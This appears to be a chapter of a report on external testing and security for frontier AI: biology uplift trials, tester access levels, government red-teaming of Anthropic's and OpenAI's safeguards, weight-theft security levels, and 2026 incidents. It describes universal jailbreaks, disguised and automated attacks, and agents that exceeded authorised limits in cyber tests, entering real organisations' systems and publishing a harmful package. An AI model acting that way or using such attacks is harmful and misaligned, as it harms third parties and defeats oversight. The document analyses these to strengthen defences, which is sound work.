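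Her worry about data applies more to the wider relationship than to the classifier. For the classifier, NNSA handed over only a list it had prepared for sharing. But Axios reports that the partnership also explored how to use Claude in top secret environments, and Anthropic later announced a broader partnership with the Energy Department in which Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. A government can use a model on its own data without giving that data to the company, for example on the cloud system for restricted data that NNSA (2026) set up with Amazon Web Services. Whether the data stays with the government depends on where the model runs and whether the company may train on what passes through it.

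### Biology and the Los Alamos pilot

Nobody can control bacteria and viruses the way governments control plutonium, because microbes occur in nature and multiply, and the equipment for working with them is widely available. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a lack of practical skill is one of the main barriers for an untrained person. Scientists learn to keep cells free of contamination, and to notice when cells look unhealthy, mostly by practising beside someone experienced.

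A written test cannot show whether a chatbot can replace that practice. In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, to test this in a real lab. They planned to give novices and experts harmless tasks resembling steps in more dangerous work and see whether GPT-4o, which could respond to images and speech, helped them. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research budget, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

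The published study was much smaller than the plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work, and no experts. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with the o1 model, and five could use only the internet. The participants had three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. Chemical analysis confirmed that the bacteria had made proinsulin in three cases in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the result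 harder to interpret. The researchers called the study a pilot and said it was too small for statistical significance.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early trials, volunteers found a version of ChatGPT with voice and video distracting, and its instructions included pressing red buttons on machines that had none. The researchers switched to text, which gave better instructions, but these were often so long that they slowed people down. One safeguard the researchers suggest is for models to refuse detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That might hinder someone making a weapon alone, but it would also frustrate many students.

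### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The first group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people could use only the internet.

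The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks made up the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they imitate the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself, so that participants could practise the skills without making anything dangerous. The team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task:

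| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage. But with so few successes, one or two lucky people could change the result. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

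Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. A modest benefit is the best guess, partly because the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

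The models were weakest at helping participants assemble DNA, which required choosing the right fragments. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to rate its help lower, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

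Written tests had suggested a much bigger effect. One of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports another study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. That study also used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results can be explained by the tasks but not by better models. A person who gets a good answer on a screen still has to carry it out at a lab bench.

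### What the trial cannot settle about newer models

Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025. Most of the trial used models released before July of that year; participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and they note that people are also getting better at using AI.

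Newer models may have overcome the problem that held novices back most. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software work, finds that leading models match or exceed human experts. One of the tasks is designing DNA fragments. If models now choose the right fragments, repeating the trial could produce a very different result for assembling DNA, though this is a guess until someone does it. *ABC-Bench* also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A person with access to such a robot would need less manual skill.

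The trial's tasks were also easier than making a real weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find suppliers or set up machines. They practised the steps separately and never had to combine them into a single project. But they were beginners with eight weeks to learn, and a determined group could take longer or recruit a trained biologist.

The trial is relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 level, which concerns people with basic training, but it gives little information about CB-2, which concerns replacing rare experts. Someone with experience can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, so a model that barely helps a novice may help a specialist a lot.

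Most later laboratory work has not tested whether models help novices. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI published a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 improved a method for copying DNA. Human scientists carried out the experiments and reported the results back to the model, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). The study shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to skilled people.

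The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. They used either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model that people could already download. Outside influenza experts helped write the marking scheme. The comparison is useful for judging what releasing Beam would add to a danger that already exists. But Reflection acknowledges that the trial could not show whether the plans would work, and its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

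UK AISI tested its non-experts' protocols in a laboratory, but nobody has published a randomised laboratory trial of models from 2026 as large as Hong and colleagues' trial.

Part of the reason is that a developer cannot run an eight-week trial before every decision about a model's risk rating. Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their study in July 2024, and the results appeared 17 months later, when OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5. Hong and colleagues took six months after their last session to publish. By contrast, OpenAI needed only a few days of tests to decide that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra.

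Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a compromise in which several organisations jointly run one or more large laboratory studies, find out exactly where AI helps people and where it fails them, and use those findings to design a cheap test for every new model. But each new model may fail in different places, so someone would have to repeat the laboratory work from time to time. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial, and it is looking for funders and partners.

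Developers would also need to decide beforehand what result would change their plans. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but developers can use it in their planning. A fivefold effect would be well above the range that Hong and colleagues found in 2025.

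## What outside testers need access to

An outside partner's findings depend on what the developer lets it see. NNSA, for example, never saw the real conversations that Anthropic's nuclear classifier checked. Outside testers of a model's abilities or safeguards face the same limit. If they find nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or they may have lacked the access to find the danger.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time to test it. A developer can provide a lot of one type of access but little of another.

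### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can test the public product after release, which is enough to show that an ordinary user can get a particular dangerous answer. But if the product doesn't give one, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. Developers also limit how many requests an account can send, which keeps samples small. These tests also come too late to affect the release.

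A helpful-only model does not refuse requests, so testers can use it to assess what knowledge the model has. This lets them estimate what someone could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak, but it does not show how hard such a jailbreak would be to find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card shows how a model's refusals can limit outside testing. In April 2026, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters off, but the model itself still refused often enough to limit what SecureBio could conclude from one set of tasks. CAISI also received a version that refused less. It compared GPT-5.5 with the helpful-only version of GPT-5 and saw no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security.

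Testers who get access to safeguards during development can find design faults while the developer can still fix them. If they first see the safeguards in the finished product, the developer may only have time to block the specific attack they report. But a prototype may differ from the version customers get, so someone has to test that version too.

Outside testers need to see classifier scores, which show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. A classifier typically scores each conversation and blocks it if the score is too high, but an ordinary user learns only whether the request got through. A tester with only that information can't tell whether the classifier stopped an attack easily or just barely.

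Internal documents help testers decide where to look. A detailed content policy, for example, lists the requests that a safeguard should block, so testers can tell a failure from a deliberate choice to allow something. With full records of past tests, they can check whether the developer has published only its best results. Embedded evaluators, who have access close to an employee's, could look for such records themselves. Other testers may have to rely on what the company tells them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not confirm this from the assurance alone.

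The common terms for testers' access describe how far they can see into the model. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and may let testers train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they also see all the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a less common term, "outside-the-box", for access to documents, training data and source code.

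Deeper access can expose abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Safety training may suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. A tester with only black-box access cannot rule out that such knowledge remains. But the evidence for white-box testing comes from models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model, so it is unclear how much it would add there.

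Testers need time to use this access. In one to three weeks, they can usually run the tests they already have and find the obvious weaknesses, but they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April. It did not systematically test whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, and said it remained uncertain about them.

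Outside testers also need enough computing power. UK AISI limited how much text GPT-5.5 could process in each cyber test, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limits. The scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of what the model could do.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three access levels (AL), each of which includes the one before.

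| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, a helpful-only version, classifiers that testers can switch off | Outline of training topics and internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds next-word probabilities, classifier responses and further training on testers' data | Adds internal test methods and settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
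| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the classifiers | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

They think developers could provide AL2 today without much risk to security. But the one-week tests of Claude and GPT-5.5 were too short to meet even AL1.

A developer can make up for some limits on outside testing. If testers have little time, for example, the developer can give them the model's next-word probabilities, which let them get precise results from fewer samples. But some kinds of access have no good substitute. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, is very hard to find by questioning a model, even for someone who has read everything about how the company trained it.

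### What the EU Code means by appropriate access

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Within the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

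The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company can meet that standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods. Best practice means the methods that developers accept as the best available at the time, and the state of the art goes beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

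One weakness of the definition of best practice is that it depends on what the developers themselves accept. If they all gave testers a week, that might come to look like best practice. The Code's introduction partly guards against this by saying that companies will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, AL1 would be enough for a minor update, but a model like GPT-6 Astra would need AL2.

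Charnock and colleagues also describe 20 business days as a requirement for most evaluations, but the Code gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A company that allows only a week has therefore not automatically broken the Code, but it should be able to explain why a week was enough.

Companies can skip outside evaluation if a new model is as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they search early and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. They agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when it would materially increase the risk.

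According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and can include demanding access to models. The April tests of GPT-5.5 took place before that date. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that, in practice, outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion.

### The 2025 tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

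On 12 September 2025, both companies described how CAISI and UK AISI had tested their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work. The two government bodies attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They did some of this testing before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

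Anthropic gave outside testers prototypes of the safeguards and models with protection ranging from none to full. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also see classifier scores and read design documents, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules about forbidden requests. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases.

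Anthropic described five kinds of findings but did not publish the number of weaknesses. The findings included hidden instructions that misled the classifiers, requests in code and other ways of disguising harmful text. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically.

The most important finding was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, which evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack, because it concluded that the design was vulnerable to a whole class of attacks. This is the best example of why testers should see safeguards early, since a company is less likely to make such a change to a finished product.

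OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access OpenAI gave UK AISI to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and it turned off some safeguards and account bans during testing. The teams met about once a week.

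UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product and others by retraining classifiers or enforcing its rules differently, but did not say how long the fixes took. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

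The repairs made within one business day came from separate work with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over someone's session and impersonate them on websites. This was an ordinary security problem rather than a route to mass casualties, but it shows how such testing works. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time.

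Deep access also had a drawback. OpenAI pointed out that a real attacker, who would lack inside information and could be banned, would have struggled to find some of the failures UK AISI found. By the end of the testing, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Testers therefore need inside access to find weaknesses, and then ordinary access to see how easily an outsider could exploit them.

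Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in reporting success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent body, wrote that the work had led to concrete security improvements. But neither body published its own count of the weaknesses or said how many of the fixes it had checked.

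### What reports from 2025 and 2026 add

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier, up from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* attributes such gains to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models, and says that protection varies widely between subjects.

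In spring 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer can avoid this by leaving time for outside testers to test the updated safeguards.

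If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also overstate how much protection it offers. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The arithmetic of limited testing

Suppose an attack succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of finding the weakness is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This chance is 39% with 500 attempts and 99.3% with 5,000. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

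A team that fails 500 times has ruled out little. By the 3/*n* rule for zero successes, the true success rate could still be about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. Attackers can also make many more attempts than testers. If they made a million attempts at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 would succeed, unless monitoring and bans stopped them first.

Real attempts are not independent, because testers tend to try variations on ideas they already have. If there is a 50% chance that none of a team's methods can expose the weakness, 5,000 attempts will find it only about half the time, and more attempts with the same methods cannot raise the chance above 50%.

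UK AISI's tests of models show a similar effect. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would have solved 1 − 0.476⁵, or 97.6%, within five attempts. It solved only 71.4%. The margins of error are nearly 20 percentage points, but the gap suggests GPT-5.4 could not do some of the tasks however often it tried.

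Testers also learn from their attempts, which improves their odds. CAISI had no working attack on ChatGPT Agent until it thought of combining the flaws. About half its attempts then succeeded, so the new idea helped more than thousands of repeated attempts would have.

Testers learn faster with deeper access. Suppose an attack must pass three safeguards, and a random attempt has an independent 1 in 10 chance of passing each. Testers who see only the final result need 1,000 attempts on average to pass all three. If they can test each safeguard with the other two switched off, they need about 10 attempts per safeguard, or 30 in total. They must then combine the three methods and test the combination on the complete system, where it may fail.

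Classifier scores show testers which attacks nearly worked, so they can improve those instead of starting again. Next-word probabilities let testers calculate how likely the model is to give a particular rare answer without asking it thousands of times, though they still have to think of that answer first.

Deeper access may also help explain why OpenAI's own search found jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that the outside testers had missed, though the search used a lot of computing power.

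### What developers stand to lose

Developers worry most about leaks. A list of weaknesses in a classifier would help attackers if it leaked, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also pass on trade secrets, even without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries already manage the risks of outside access. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts, record what they do and let them read the most sensitive documents only on site. Contracts can forbid disclosure. Tools that hide a company's secrets during tests are promising but still too slow for routine use on large models.

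Anthropic and OpenAI shared a lot in 2025, which suggests they thought the risk was manageable, at least with government teams. This is weaker evidence that the risk is manageable with small private evaluators, which may not be able to afford the same security.

Government testers can have security problems too. During a routine UK AISI cyber test that began in July 2026, AI agents exceeded what the testers had authorised and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The accident involved misbehaviour by the agents, not misuse by people. The institute has since changed the security of its test systems, but a developer can reasonably ask to inspect a tester's security before handing over a model without safeguards.

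Supporting outside testers also takes staff time. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and met its team about weekly for months, and the people who can do that work are often the ones who build the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. This saves some time, but engineers still have to explain the system and fix the problems testers find. Small developers would find it hardest to spare the staff, and the Code lets smaller companies ask the EU's AI Office for help.

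Anthropic uses bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report weaknesses. It found that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require detailed knowledge of the system.

Finally, outside testing can delay a release. Twenty business days is four weeks, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer apply. One possible solution is a collaboration that isn't tied to a single launch, like OpenAI's with UK AISI. Testers who already know the safeguards can start on a new version sooner and spend the last days checking what has changed. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5, which would reveal any differences, but only after people had begun using it.

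The delay may also be smaller than it seems when a model is dangerous enough to need new safeguards anyway. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release contained 19 weekdays, so a full outside evaluation that began on the first day would have delayed the release by about a day.

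## Secure infrastructure for models and for dangerous tests

Outside testers often work with models whose safeguards the developer has switched off, so a leak or accident can do more harm than one involving the public product. Developers need secure infrastructure to keep thieves from copying the model weights, isolate dangerous tests from the real world, and let outsiders run tests without either side exposing its secrets.

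Protecting model weights and containing dangerous tests require separate defences, because a model whose weights are well guarded could still attack an outside website during a test, and sealing the test does not stop someone from copying the weights from another server.

### Why theft undoes the other safeguards

Classifiers, account bans and jailbreak patches work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's trained refusals with a little further training, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

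Using a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief needs the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) as well as its weights, but the architecture is easier to steal and may be possible to work out from the weights. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

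### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from tricking an employee to staging an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
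|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
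| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, two layers would let through 1 attack in 100 and four would let through 1 in 10,000. But an employee with valid passwords may get past several layers at once, which is why RAND wants few people to have access.

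The size of the weights helps defenders. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it through that connection, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought limiting the transfer rate was extremely useful, while others thought it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

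They disagreed even more about attacks by states. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore informed estimates, and a company that follows every measure at SL4 may still lose its weights to an attacker that SL4 is meant to stop.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, which is hard to combine with near-total isolation. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is developing prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. Its work is still a proposal for what companies should build.

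Like weights, the methods and know-how that make models better are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the organisation's security levels to cover them. A thief who learns these methods still has to pay for training, but a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation, and no limit on outgoing data can prevent that.

### What developers claim about their security

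In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security, because it expected Claude Mythos Preview to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the model weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

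Several of these steps resemble RAND's measures, but Anthropic did not say which level it had reached or name an outside body that had checked. In June it judged that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected abilities, which suggests that it was below SL5. This admission is more credible than a favourable claim would be because it does not help the company. OpenAI announced stronger protection for GPT-6 Astra's weights in August.

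In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies do not publish their security levels and offers only a personal estimate. The speaker also says that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers. Any company that allows this falls short of SL2.

Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but they could say more without helping an attacker. At SL3, RAND calls for a well-funded outside team to attack the system with access to its design and code. A developer could publish the team's name, the date of the test and the level the team thought the system met, so that outsiders wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

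### What governments can add

Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published cases will underestimate its most capable opponents. It can hire former intelligence officers, who know how such operations work, but their knowledge goes out of date. Only a government can warn the company about an operation that government spies have just discovered.

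Governments also have buildings, networks and staff with security clearances for handling secrets. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the United States gives its most sensitive classified information. RAND expected that companies would need help from the national security community to achieve it.

Testers need such facilities when their questions are secret. NNSA's staff, for example, tested Claude's nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. The agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 also support testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Outsiders cannot tell from the agreements how much of this testing has happened.

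A government facility is not automatically safe. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. Installing the model inside a government network also creates another copy of the weights to guard. If the test results are classified, the engineers who have to fix the model may not be allowed to read them.

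### The testing accidents of 2026

In 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These were accidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, not cases of people misusing a model. They matter for misuse because, when a model's safeguards are turned off for a test, isolating the test is the main protection for everyone else.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had put a barrier in place, but it failed. Hugging Face's own security team discovered the intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed what had happened, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated.

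The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The contractor Irregular had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew this because of a misunderstanding between them.

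The models had to find a piece of hidden information on another machine. When they came across real companies, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the made-up target shared its name with a real website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another case, the model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

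Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more carefully. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This standard is sensible because a developer can refuse to supply an unprotected model until it has seen proof that the environment is sealed. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

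Irregular's tests produced accidents with other companies' models too. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its evaluator had misconfigured a test of its Muse Spark model. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular and lists OpenAI among the developers affected. Irregular replied that the models had not escaped from a sandbox and that it had no open problems. The distinction between an escape and a misconfigured test helps engineers decide what to repair, but it made no difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

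Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger.

UK AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Of 122 runs with live internet access, 10 (8.2%) contained actions that the testers had not authorised, and Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that UK AISI found no sandbox escape and no resulting real-world harm in the Mythos 5 case. Because UK AISI had chosen to allow the connection, it was responsible for making sure that the models stayed within their limits.

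Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is not comparable with UK AISI's 1 in 12. All of UK AISI's 122 runs had live internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's tests ran in environments without a connection. A comparison would require knowing how many of Anthropic's runs had both an open connection and a reason to use it.

Internet access is hard to justify for most tests while testers cannot reliably stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. Some testers want it because real attackers have it, so a test without it may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model.

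### What Anthropic changed after the accidents

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon resumed the internal ones, and by 31 August outside partners were testing its unreleased models again. So for up to 39 days, the accidents also deprived the company of outside scrutiny of the cyber abilities that criminals might misuse.

Before the accidents, Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

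The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another one.
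- State clearly which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model continuously and stop it if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access is false and gives the model a reason to think that the real systems it finds are simulated.

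These rules require little new technology. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Checking whether a machine is connected to the internet is one of those methods. But the rules will help only if someone enforces them, and a small evaluator may not have the staff to monitor thousands of runs in real time.

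### How a test can keep both sides' secrets

A tester who sends questions through a developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer. Even if the developer promises not to keep the questions, they could accidentally end up in training data, and a later model might then score well because it was trained on them. Questions in weapons tests may also be dangerous or classified. The tester could avoid revealing the questions by running the model on its own computers, but few developers will share their models' weights.

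*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip's manufacturer builds in secret numbers that let the chip sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes.

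A test then works as follows:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service. It can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
2. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
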